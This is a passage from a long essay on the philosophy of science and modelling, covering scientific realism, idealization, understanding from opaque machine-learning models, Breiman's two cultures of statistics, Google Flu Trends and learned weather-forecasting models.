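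He also separated explanation from truth. Newton's gravity explains the tides and Bohr's atom explains the light from hydrogen, though both theories are false. For van Fraassen an explanation is an answer to a question, and what counts as a good answer depends on who is asking. With the Sun halfway up the sky, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. Anyone can work out either length from the other, yet people normally say that the pole explains the shadow. Van Fraassen told a story about a tower whose owner built it just high enough for its shadow to cover a certain terrace at sunset. There, he thought, the shadow explains the height. (A critic could answer that the owner's wish does the explaining.)

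### Would success be a miracle?

Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* takes up van Fraassen's example of similar everyday reasoning, in which he hears scratching in the wall, his cheese disappears, and he infers that there is a mouse. Van Fraassen accepts the mouse because somebody could see it, but he does not accept the electron. He explains the success of science in Darwinian terms, with theories competing and only those that fit the observable regularities surviving. This explains why the theories in textbooks have good records, but it does less to explain why they go on to succeed in cases that nobody used to select them, as quantum mechanics did with helium.

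Larry Laudan attacked Putnam's argument in 1981 with a list of theories that succeeded but that scientists later abandoned. One was the caloric theory, which treated heat as a weightless fluid. Newton's formula for the speed of sound, √(P/ρ), where P is the air's pressure and ρ its density, gives 280 metres per second at 0 °C, but the measured speed is 331. In 1816 Laplace argued that a sound wave squeezes the air too quickly for heat to escape, which makes the air springier. This multiplies the speed by √γ, where γ is the ratio of the air's heat capacities at constant pressure and constant volume, 1.4, and gives 331. Laplace thought the squeezing released caloric, which does not exist.

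John Worrall proposed a compromise in 1989, based on the theory of light that Augustin Fresnel developed in the 1820s. Fresnel pictured light as vibrations of the ether, an elastic substance filling space. From this he derived how much light a surface reflects. For light that vibrates in the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, the reflected amplitude, as a share of the incoming one, is

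tan(i − r)/tan(i + r),

where i is the angle at which the light arrives and r the angle at which it continues inside the glass. When i + r reaches 90 degrees the denominator becomes infinite, so the glass should reflect none of this light. For ordinary glass this happens at about 56 degrees, and experiments agree. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, in which light is a wave in electric and magnetic fields, gives exactly the same formula. Worrall concluded that Fresnel had been right about the structure of light and wrong about its nature, and that realists should believe in the structure.

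Equations seldom survive so neatly, since Newton's law of gravity lives on only as a limiting case of Einstein's. Kyle Stanford, in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003), makes a more general objection, that people can pick out the sound parts of an old theory only with the help of the new one. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that waves needed something to wave in, so the ether hardly looked like the optional part. (Effective theories partly meet this objection, because physicists can calculate in advance which results do not depend on unknown details.)

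### Laws that are false of real things

In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Nancy Cartwright accepted that electrons exist but argued that the most admired laws of physics are false when taken literally, and that they explain so much partly because they are false. Her main example, in the essay *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, is the law of gravitation. According to the law, two one-gram beads 10 centimetres apart attract each other with a force of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ newtons. If each bead has about 540,000 extra electrons, the electrical repulsion between them is equally strong and the total force is zero, so the law is false as a description of what the beads do.

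A defender of the law of gravitation can add the condition "if no other forces are at work", but then the law does not apply to charged beads. The defender could instead say that the law describes only the gravitational part of the force. Cartwright replied that people add the parts on paper, but only the total force acts on the bead. Lewis Creary proposed that some laws describe influences, such as gravity, and others describe how influences combine. Cartwright thought this plausible for mechanics, which has a general rule for adding forces, but pointed out that most of science has no general rule for combining influences. Under Fick's law of 1855, for example, the flow of a dissolved substance is proportional to how steeply its concentration changes. But if one end of the vessel is hotter, the substance can flow even where its concentration is uniform, and engineers account for this by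 adding a term that suits few other cases.

Nancy Cartwright concluded that laws face a trade-off between breadth and accuracy. A law that explains many different cases must keep the same form in all of them, so it misdescribes most of them. In *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, she said her target was certain very abstract principles, not realism.

Cartwright seems right that explaining widely and describing correctly are different achievements, and anybody forecasting the behaviour of a complicated machine has to deal with the difference. But if an experimenter removes the extra electrons from the beads, they will attract each other with the full 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ newtons. The law of gravitation implied this while the beads were still charged, so it was true of something about them, even if it did not describe their behaviour at the time. In 1983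 Cartwright considered the idea that laws describe the powers bodies have, but thought nobody had worked it out well enough. She developed it in later books.

### Models between theory and the world

If fundamental laws rarely describe real situations, scientists need something to connect the two. Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison argued in *Models as Mediators* (1999) that models can do this because scientists build them partly independently of both theory and data. One of Morrison's cases is the flow of a fluid past a solid. Around 1900 physicists had equations that included friction, but they could not solve them for such flows. They could solve the equations of a frictionless theory, but that theory implies that a body moving steadily through a fluid meets no resistance.

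In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl, who had watched water flow past objects in a small tank, divided the fluid into two regions. He kept friction in a thin layer next to the surface and ignored it everywhere else. For smooth flow along a flat plate the layer's thickness is roughly

5√(νx/U),

where U is the speed of the fluid, x the distance from the front edge and ν a measure of the fluid's stickiness. In a wind of 10 metres per second the layer is about 4 millimetres thick half a metre from the edge. Within it the equations become simple enough to solve, and they give the resistance. Neither theory told Prandtl to divide the fluid, but he could not have calculated anything without their equations.

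In his 1987 essay *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, William Wimsatt argued that a false model can be useful because of the way it fails. His main example comes from genetics. Genes lie in rows on chromosomes, and when a fly makes eggs, paired chromosomes swap stretches. Suppose a swap occurs between genes A and B in 10 per cent of eggs, and between B and its neighbour C in another 10 per cent. If swaps were independent, as J. B. S. Haldane's model of 1919 assumes, 1 per cent of eggs would have both swaps. Geneticists find far fewer in fruit flies, because one swap hinders another nearby, and they can use the shortfall to measure how strong this effect is.

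Haldane's model serves the same purpose as Newton's model of a planet attracted only by the Sun. Someone who fitted a flexible curve to the counts would have matched them better but might never have noticed the shortfall.

### What a false assumption adds to an explanation

Philosophers have sorted idealizations by what scientists do with them. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) uses a classification by Alkistis Elliott-Graves and Michael Weisberg. Galilean idealizations make a problem solvable, and scientists remove them as their methods improve. Minimal idealizations keep only the factors that matter, and restoring the others would spoil the explanation. Scientists may also use several models that each explain one part of a system, without combining them. Philosophers disagree mainly about minimal idealizations, because scientists do not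 plan to remove them.

The simple derivation of the ideal gas law assumes that molecules fly from wall to wall without hitting one another. In ordinary air, a molecule has some seven billion collisions a second and travels only about 70 nanometres between them. Michael Strevens argued in *Depth* (2008) that an explanation should contain only factors that make a difference to what it explains. Collisions make no difference to the pressure, because colliding molecules pass momentum to each other without changing the total. For Strevens, a physicist who falsely assumes there are no collisions therefore conveys a truth, that they don't matter to the pressure, much as with Musgrave's negligibility assumptions.

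Angela Potochnik argued in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that scientists also leave out things that matter a great deal. Biologists studying natural selection, for example, often assume an infinite population, in which a gene that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring is certain to spread. In a real population, a single new copy of that gene dies out by chance about 98 per cent of the time. Biologists leave chance out anyway when they want to show the pattern that selection produces. Potochnik concluded that science aims more at understanding than at truth, and that people with different interests need different idealizations.

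Catherine Elgin went further in *True Enough* (2017), arguing that the falsehood in an idealization itself contributes to understanding, so nobody needs to translate it into a truth. For her, an idealization works somewhat like a paint sample, which shows a colour by being an example of it. An imaginary gas displays a relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Real gases share this relation, but their other properties obscure it.

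In 2019 Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa replied that only the true parts of an idealization help people understand, and that the false parts are merely convenient. An example in Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, seems to support them, although he uses it for another purpose. A student describes a sample of radioactive barium by the equation

dN/dt = −λN,

in which the number of nuclei N shrinks smoothly. Real nuclei decay one at a time and at random. Starting from 1,000 nuclei, the equation gives exactly 500 after one half-life (about two and a half minutes), while the actual number typically differs from this by about 16. What the student understands is that the average rate of decay is proportional to the number left, and that is true. The smoothness only makes the calculation easier.

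Phase transitions are a harder case. Strictly, a magnet has a sharp critical temperature only if it is infinitely large, so the false assumption of infinite size looks indispensable. But renormalization implies that in a magnet ten million atoms across, the transition is blurred by only about one part in a hundred billion, too little for any experiment to detect. The critics seem to be right about cases like these, where the false assumption stands in for a true claim about what is negligible. Potochnik's example doesn't fit this pattern, because chance is not negligible for a new gene.

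Henk de Regt shifted attention from the model to the person using it. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he argued that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, meaning that they can see its consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who grasps the kinetic theory of gases can see that heating a gas in a closed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

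De Regt's account, which ties understanding to skill in using a theory, explains why scientists value simple models even when a computer has more accurate ones. But people can be just as skilled with a false theory. An astronomer trained on Ptolemy could see at once that Mars should look brightest while it moves backwards across the sky, since it is then on the near side of its epicycle. De Regt accepts that false theories can provide understanding. However, the astronomer's skill does not show that planets ride on epicycles, so de Regt's account works as an account of explanation only if explanations need not be true.

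### When nobody understands the model

These accounts mostly concern models that somebody understands. A learned model, usually a neural network trained on data, can forecast well even though its builders cannot explain how. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding the world with such models is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is meant to represent, rather than the model's opacity.

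Sullivan starts from Thomas Schelling's model, in which two kinds of coin on a checkerboard represent two groups of people. A coin moves if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind, so a coin with eight neighbours stays put if three are of its own kind. The board still ends up segregated. The model shows how mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they did so in any real city. Limited evidence that they had came only in the early 1990s. Nobody needed to trace each coin's path or know the simulation's programming language to understand how segregation could arise this way.

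Sullivan then compares three equally opaque neural networks. One identifies skin cancer from photographs, and doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. Another, called deep patient, predicts diseases from medical records, but it seems partly to track whether a doctor ordered a test. The third was shown five dating-site photographs of each of two men, one gay and one straight, and picked out the gay man 91 per cent of the time. Its makers offered this result as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network had picked up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, so it gave no insight into where sexual orientation comes from.

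The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart disagree that opacity is harmless. People can reason about the rules of Schelling's checkerboard because he chose them, but a network's rules come out of training and are too complicated to state. Scientists can safely use a program that computes factorials without knowing its method, because they know what a factorial is. A network that labels images is different, because nobody can list the correct label for each of the roughly 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images 28 pixels square. Users know that the network did well on test images, but it may have done so for the wrong reason. One model trained on hospital records linked asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, apparently because patients with asthma had received more intensive care. Sending them home on that basis would have been dangerous. Räz and Beisbart grant that networks can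 reveal connections, which gives a weaker kind of understanding than an explanation does.

Both sides have a point. Evidence about the world has to settle whether asthma protects anyone, but people will look for that evidence only if they know the model relies on asthma. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that scientists can establish trust in a method without understanding how it works, as they did with microscopes. Sullivan's later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, adds that scientists need both more validation and more transparency when mistakes would be more serious.

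Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect view of the inside of a network would not be enough. They discuss networks trained to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. Software that highlights the parts of an image a network relies on showed correctly that these parts included the left and right markers and the edges of the picture. Images of infected and healthy patients had come from different sources, and the markers revealed which. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance.

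A worse case is a false clue that holds in every hospital. Suppose technicians everywhere position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that relies on posture would then make the same predictions on all available data as one that detects disease, and more data of the same kind would never distinguish them. Someone would have to X-ray a sick patient in the position used for healthy ones. Oh and Jin argue that even a network that is right about every possible case may not share the mechanism at work in the world, since different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. A faithful account of the network therefore supplies hypotheses about the world that only outside evidence can confirm.

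Anyone could see from Ptolemy's astronomical model that three of its epicycles keep step with the Sun. This was a clue that the Earth moves, but the model could not confirm it.

Freeborn is more generous to neural networks. He counts a system as understanding something if its internal model captures real regularities compactly enough to predict new cases, and argues that networks often meet this standard. But their understanding is "fractured", spread over many locally reliable pieces. Evidence for one piece may not support the others, whereas in Newton's theory evidence about cannonballs also supports what the theory says about planets. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, similarly describe explanation as accounting for many observations with few reusable mechanisms. They cite networks trained on gene activity in single cells, whose inner workings reflect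 which genes are active together rather than which genes control others. These networks predicted the effects of interventions, in this case disturbing a gene, no better than simpler methods did, though a model that had captured the mechanism should have predicted them well. Posner and colleagues want to build mechanisms into training instead of looking for them afterwards.

Mathematics now has the converse case, a result that is certain before people understand it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies a tight limit on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from Gauss's estimate. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean,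 a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. At one line a second without a break, the first version would take 197 days to read and the shorter one 21 hours. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is formally complete, with no idealization and no error to estimate, but readers still have to find the ideas among its steps to understand why the hypothesis is true. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, compares theories made by AI to the moves of a chess engine, which players trust because the engine wins. A machine-checked proof deserves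 more trust than a winning record because it covers every case, but it can be checked without anyone grasping its main idea.

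## Prediction put first: statistics and large data sets, 2001 to 2014, and the debate since

Statisticians were arguing about models that nobody can interpret long before philosophers took up the subject. In 2001 Leo Breiman, a probability theorist who had spent thirteen years as a consultant before joining the statistics department at Berkeley, told his colleagues that they worried too much about the equations in their models and too little about whether the models could predict anything.

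### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs, such as a patient's blood tests, into an outcome, such as whether the patient survives. He described two cultures of data analysis. People in the first, which he estimated included 98 per cent of statisticians, write down an equation for what happens inside the box, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. People in the second treat the inside as unknown and look for any procedure that forecasts the outcome well. They judge a procedure with a held-out test, fitting it to part of the data and counting its mistakes on the rest.

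Breiman had learned the second way as a consultant. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in unknown compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure. He used 25,000 of them to build a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the spectrum, and it was right for 95 per cent of the other 5,000. Another project, to forecast ozone in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead from more than 450 weather readings, failed because it gave too many false alarms.

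Box had told analysts to find a model's faults by examining its residuals. Breiman thought this worked only for problems with few variables. He simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled amount of curvature, and the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. An analyst may therefore accept a bad model, or several models that seem to fit well but contradict one another.

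Breiman named the contradictions the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people tell very different stories about the same death. In an invented example, a hospital has the results of two blood tests for each of four patients and wants to predict how long each will stay.

| Patient | Test A | Test B | Days in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
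| 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

One analyst uses the rule "days = A" and another uses "days = B". Each rule is right for the first two patients and off by one day for the other two, so they are equally accurate. But if a drug lowers A by 2 and doesn't change B, the first analyst expects patients to go home two days earlier, and the second expects no change.

With real data, far more models can fit about equally well. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and Breiman wrote that many of the resulting equations generally have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points, and got 32 different solutions with about equal errors on held-out data.

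Breiman's remedy was to combine many models. A random forest consists of perhaps a hundred decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data with a random choice of variables, and its forecast is the outcome most of the trees predict. He tried one on data from 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 measurements each. Forecasting that every patient survives is wrong for 20.6 per cent of them. Logistic regression, the standard equation for yes-or-no outcomes, was wrong for 17.4 per cent of held-out patients, and the forest was wrong for 12.3 per cent.

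He shuffled each measurement among the patients in turn and checked how much the errors rose, to see which ones the forest relied on. Two stood out, and using either one alone gave an error of 14.3 per cent. The two were so closely correlated that either could replace the other. As a result, earlier analysts, who selected variables afresh from many resamples of the data, had never found either one consistently.

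Breiman concluded that a more accurate model also gives more reliable information about nature. That seems right about which measurements carry information, but it doesn't follow that the model gives more reliable information about causes. The two hepatitis measurements may have no effect on survival. Similarly, the analysts can't learn from the hospital's table what the drug will do.

### What the critics said

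The journal printed four replies. David Cox accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a pure forecasting procedure may be best for floods or short-term economic forecasts, where the future resembles the data. But he noted that people often want forecasts for quite different conditions, such as the future course in Britain of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, or the effect on American cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by a tenth. Lucas had made a similar complaint about using fitted economic models to choose policies. Breiman agreed that questions like Cox's call for a model built on scientific knowledge. This was a large concession, since it applies to most new kinds of case and many interventions.

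Bradley Efron of Stanford warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily pick favourable examples and put less effort into the dull old standard. He wrote that a post office is happy with any procedure that reads addresses correctly, but that most statistical surveys are meant to identify causes.

Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, mostly agreed with Breiman. But he pointed out that a held-out sample usually comes from the same population at the same time as the rest of the data, and borrowers change. His company rebuilt some of its main models every 18 to 24 months. One of his models had 162 weights, only one of them statistically significant, but it held up better than he had feared, outperforming a smaller model on samples taken one, two and three years later.

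Twenty years later, the statistician Robert Kass had hardly changed his mind. In *The Two Cultures* he called Breiman's observations important but objected that Breiman had put prediction before explanation, and so mischaracterised science by defining it in terms of one of its parts.

Even so, practice has moved in Breiman's direction. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched the titles and abstracts of 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 for the names of 255 techniques. Logistic regression was the most common over the whole period. Since about 2015, mentions of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) have grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole, while logistic and linear regression have become relatively less common, even in the health sciences. The study counted which techniques researchers named, not what they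 used them for, and many people use logistic regression only to predict.

### When leaving out a true cause improves the forecast

The two cultures often choose different models from the same data, and Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gave a mathematical reason for it. The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

error = noise + bias² + variance.

The noise is the scatter that would remain even with a perfect model. The bias is the systematic error of a model with the wrong form. The variance comes from estimating parameters with limited data, and for a fitted equation it averages pσ²/n, as in Box's argument for parsimony. Someone testing an explanation wants as little bias as possible, while a forecaster wants the smallest total of the three and will accept some bias if that reduces the variance by more.

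Suppose wheat yields depend on rainfall and, weakly, on whether clover grew in the field the year before. Clover adds 2 bushels an acre, so if half the fields had clover, their yields average 1 bushel above the mean for their rainfall and the others average 1 below. Everything else adds random scatter with a standard deviation of 10 bushels, so the noise, measured as a variance, is 100. An equation without clover has a squared bias of 1. An equation with clover has no bias but has three parameters to estimate instead of two.

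| Fields measured | Error with clover left out | Error with clover included |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 + 1 + 10 = 111 | 100 + 0 + 15 = 115 |
| 100 | 100 + 1 + 2 = 103 | 100 + 0 + 3 = 103 |
| 400 | 100 + 1 + 0.5 = 101.5 | 100 + 0 + 0.75 = 100.75 |

With fewer than 100 fields, the false equation gives better forecasts, but it leaves out the number a farmer needs to decide whether to plant clover.

Simulations show the same effect. *Chapter 6 Prediction*, a set of course notes, simulates data with two closely correlated causes and averages the results of 512 runs of 100 data points each. The true equation fitted the existing data better than an equation with one cause missing (a squared error of 78.4 against 79.4) but forecast new data slightly worse (83.7 against 82.9). According to Shmueli, this happens when data are noisy, effects are weak, variables are correlated and samples are small,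 conditions that are common in the social sciences. Yarkoni (2017) argues that in psychology, too, an implausible model can often forecast better than a realistic one. A model that forecasts better is therefore not necessarily closer to the truth.

Explaining and forecasting may also call for different variables. Economists studying what raises the final price in 461 eBay coin auctions left out the number of bidders because it depends on the bidders' own choices. Someone forecasting the price halfway through an auction should include that number.

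Shmueli thought that people who want explanations should also pay attention to forecasting. Of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals, 52 made predictive claims and only seven built or tested their forecasts properly. A good forecasting procedure is also a useful benchmark for a theory, because if it predicts far better than the theory, the data contain something the theory leaves out.

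### Does enough data make theory unnecessary?

Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, made a much bolder claim to the general public in *The End of Theory* (2008). He opened with Box's sentence about wrong models and replied that companies like Google "don't have to settle for models at all". With enough data, he wrote, "the numbers speak for themselves".

Google was an odd example to choose, because its search engine ranked web pages partly with PageRank, which its founders derived from a model of a bored reader who follows links at random and now and then jumps to a new page. A page ranks higher the more often this reader would land on it.

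Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), made a more careful case in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, whose title adapts Wigner's. They granted that physics has neat formulas but thought that subjects involving people, such as language, do not, noting that an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. They advised researchers to stop looking for elegant theories of such subjects and to learn from what people have already written, by then available in collections of a trillion words from the web.

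A statistical language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The simplest kind estimates these probabilities by counting. If "green" occurs 10,000 times in a collection of text and "tea" follows it 300 times, the model gives "tea" a probability of 3 per cent after "green".

The linguist Noam Chomsky had attacked this approach in 1957 with the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order. English speakers recognise the first as grammatical, though it is nonsense, and the second as a jumble. Presumably nobody had ever written either, so a model made of simple counts would rule out both. Later models avoid this by sorting words into classes c, which a program works out from the text:

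P(next word | this word) = Σ P(c | this word) × P(next word | c),

with the sum running over the classes. If a noun follows "green" 60 per cent of the time and "ideas" makes up one noun in 1,000, then "ideas" has a probability of 0.0006 after "green", even if nobody has ever put the two together. In 2000 Fernando Pereira, one of the three Google authors, trained a model of this kind on newspaper text. It made Chomsky's first sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the second.

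Chomsky objected to judging models by how well they approximate raw data. At a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2011, he said this notion of success was new in the history of science. In an interview the next year, he imagined replacing a physics department with endless videos of what happens outside the window and a computer to analyse them. He said the computer might predict what happens outside better than any physicist, but it would not give the understanding that science has always aimed at.

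Peter Norvig, another of the three, replied in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011), which borrowed Breiman's distinction. He pointed out that nearly all working systems for speech recognition and translation were statistical. He also thought language was too untidy and too much shaped by history for a few simple rules to describe. Schoolchildren learn "i before e except after c", for example, but in a trillion words of English "cie" is more than twice as common as "cei".

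Norvig's side has won the practical argument, since programs trained to predict the next word now write fluent English. But Chomsky wanted to know why human languages take the forms they do. A model that could learn any pattern would not answer that, just as combinations of circles that can trace any path do not explain why planets follow ellipses. Researchers can test how far this objection applies to neural networks. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues found that a small one learned scrambled versions of English less well than English itself.

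### Google Flu Trends

Google soon tested the value of large data sets in public. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) track the share of visits to doctors that are for flu-like illness, but they publish the figures one to two weeks late. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues at Google reasoned that sick people search the web at once, and from November 2008 the company published its own estimates, only about a day behind. They had built the model in three steps:

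1. They took the 50 million commonest searches in the United States and worked out each one's weekly share of all searches.
2. They tested each search separately against the CDC's figures, with the equation logit(visits) = a + b × logit(searches), where logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)). The figures came to 1,152 data points, from 128 weeks in nine regions.
3. They ranked the searches by how well they matched and added the best ones together until the forecasts stopped improving, which happened at 45. The forecasts got sharply worse at the 81st search, "oscar nominations".

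On weeks held back from the fitting, in 2007 and 2008, the average correlation with the official figures was 0.97.

Google's flu estimates first failed in the spring of 2009, when a new strain, H1N1, spread outside the usual season. They were far too low, and Google revised the model that September. Later estimates were too high. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that from August 2011 the estimates exceeded the official figures in 100 of 108 weeks. Early in 2013 they were more than double those figures.

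The first problem Lazer and colleagues identified was overfitting. With 50 million searches and 1,152 data points, some searches that have nothing to do with flu were bound to match. The Google team had already had to exclude some, such as those about high school basketball, and Lazer and colleagues called the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". The data points covered just four winters, in regions whose flu seasons largely coincide, so any search that peaks every winter would fit well. The equation that forecast share prices from car production had the same fault. If the points had been independent, chance alone would not have caused much trouble, because the best match among 50 million series of pure noise would have had a correlation of only about 0.16.

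They also suspected Google's repeated changes to its search page. Google began to suggest related searches, and from 2012 it offered possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes probably led people without flu to search for it more often.

Google's search data still improved forecasts when combined with official figures. During the period Lazer and colleagues tested, Google's estimates had an average error of 0.486 percentage points. A forecast from the CDC's out-of-date figures alone had an error of 0.311, and one that combined the two had an error of 0.232. The combination works because Google's errors persist from week to week, so forecasters can use recent errors to correct the next estimate. Suppose Google's estimate two weeks ago was 6 per cent, the official figure for that week turns out to be 4, and today's estimate is 6.6. Scaling today's estimate down in the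 same proportion gives 4.4. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

### Is success on a held-out test a prediction?

Breiman would have counted the correlation of 0.97 as a success, yet it gave no warning of what happened in 2009. The philosophical distinction between accommodation and prediction applies here. A theory accommodates a fact if its makers built it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if they did not. Many philosophers think prediction supports a theory more strongly. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue that most of what builders of learned models call prediction is closer to accommodation. In their view, training selects a model because it fits the patterns in its data rather than the individual examples. A held-out example from the same source has the same patterns, so the model was in effect chosen to get it right.

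Researchers trained a neural network to detect breast cancer in images of lymph nodes from one Dutch hospital. On unseen slides from that hospital, it gave a random cancerous image a higher score than a random healthy one 98 per cent of the time. On images from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently, the figure was 94 per cent. The second result is better evidence that the network had learned something about cancer, because a network that relied on the first hospital's staining would have done just as well on the first test.

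Pizzochero and Ratti argue that even the second result was mostly accommodation. They measured how far each new image lay from the most similar training images in the network's internal representation, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The median distance was 0.11 for images that the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong, so it did better on less novel images. A much larger model, which fills in hidden parts of protein sequences, had a median distance of 0.17 for its correct answers on proteins that entered the database five years after its training data ended.

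These distances are weaker evidence than the comparison of hospitals. A network puts images close together when it processes them similarly, so an image it classifies confidently tends to land near training images of the same class, wherever the image came from. Correctly classified images from the two hospitals did have almost the same distances.

A critic could also object that, by this standard, Einstein may only have accommodated the bending of starlight by the Sun rather than predicted it, because the data he knew already reflected gravity. Pizzochero and Ratti answer that he also relied on principles that did not come from those data, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, while the constraints on a neural network are not specific to its subject. This distinction seems fair, though it is one of degree.

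They conclude that a learned model should be trusted if its predictions stay accurate after conditions change. For Google Flu Trends, the held-out weeks resembled the weeks used to fit the model, and the spring 2009 flu was the first test under new conditions.

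## Learned models of weather and proteins, 2018 to 2026

Google Flu Trends only had to improve on official figures that were one to two weeks old, but learned models of weather and proteins have had harder competition. Forecasters already knew the physics of air, heat and water, and chemists can in principle work out a protein's shape from the forces between its atoms. In 2018 Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer, of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in Reading, England, trained a small neural network to forecast a single quantity on a very coarse grid. That year AlphaFold, a program from the London company DeepMind, came first in an international contest to predict protein shapes.

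### Two ways to step the weather forward

A forecast starts from an estimate of what the atmosphere is doing now. ECMWF makes this estimate, called an analysis, by combining measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short forecast made earlier (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The analysis gives the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure in every grid box.

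In a physics-based forecast, a computer then applies the equations of fluid motion and heat to find the state of each box a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the day wanted. One small part of the calculation is the temperature change caused by wind carrying air from the next box upwind:

new T = T − (u·Δt/Δx) × (T − T upwind),

where u is the wind speed, Δt the time step and Δx the width of a box. With a wind of 10 metres per second, a step of 450 seconds and boxes 9 kilometres wide, a box that is one degree warmer than its upwind neighbour cools by half a degree. At this step length a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps.

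A learned model jumps over most of these steps. In the notation of Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, slightly simplified, it calculates

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)),

where x is the list of all the numbers that describe the atmosphere, N is a neural network and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. With 6-hour steps, ten days take 40 steps. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often tens of millions of them, to reduce the average error of its forecasts over about forty years of past weather.

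Observations don't cover the whole atmosphere, so the forty years of past weather used for training come from a reanalysis, which combines observations with a physics model. ECMWF made the usual one, ERA5, by running a single version of its physics model over the old observations, and the model's equations filled in gaps such as the winds above empty oceans. A typical learned model also starts its forecasts from an analysis, an estimate of the current atmosphere made with a physics model. It therefore depends on physics for both its training data and its starting state. ECMWF is now testing, in real time, forecasts made directly from observations, without an analysis.

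### Everyday weather

Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a weather model trained on data from 1979 to 2017, in 2023. They tested it on 2018 data against ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast. GraphCast was more accurate on 90 per cent of 1,380 targets, each a weather variable at a given height and lead time. It produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one machine.

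Forecasters also want to know how uncertain a forecast is, so they run an ensemble, a set of some 50 forecasts that differ slightly. GenCast, which Ilan Price and colleagues at the same company published in December 2024, makes an ensemble by drawing random samples. It beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97 per cent of 1,320 targets. The held-out years came from the same sources as the training years, so these were tests on familiar cases.

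ECMWF put its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into full operation on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). An ensemble version, which produces 51 forecasts, followed on 1 July and runs alongside the physics system (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF found it up to 25 per cent better than the physics ensemble, but worse high in the atmosphere. A second version of AIFS went into operation on 12 May 2026. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, report that its wave-height errors are about 10 per cent smaller than the physics system's. With this upgrade, ECMWF stopped running GraphCast and three other outside models it had been testing. Dueben, who now heads Earth system modelling there, told Ruggieri (2026), in *Meteo, l’intelligenza artificiale sta riscrivendo la meteorologia*, that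 learned models have overtaken physics-based ones at medium range. Experimental versions of AIFS now forecast up to six weeks ahead, according to Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*.

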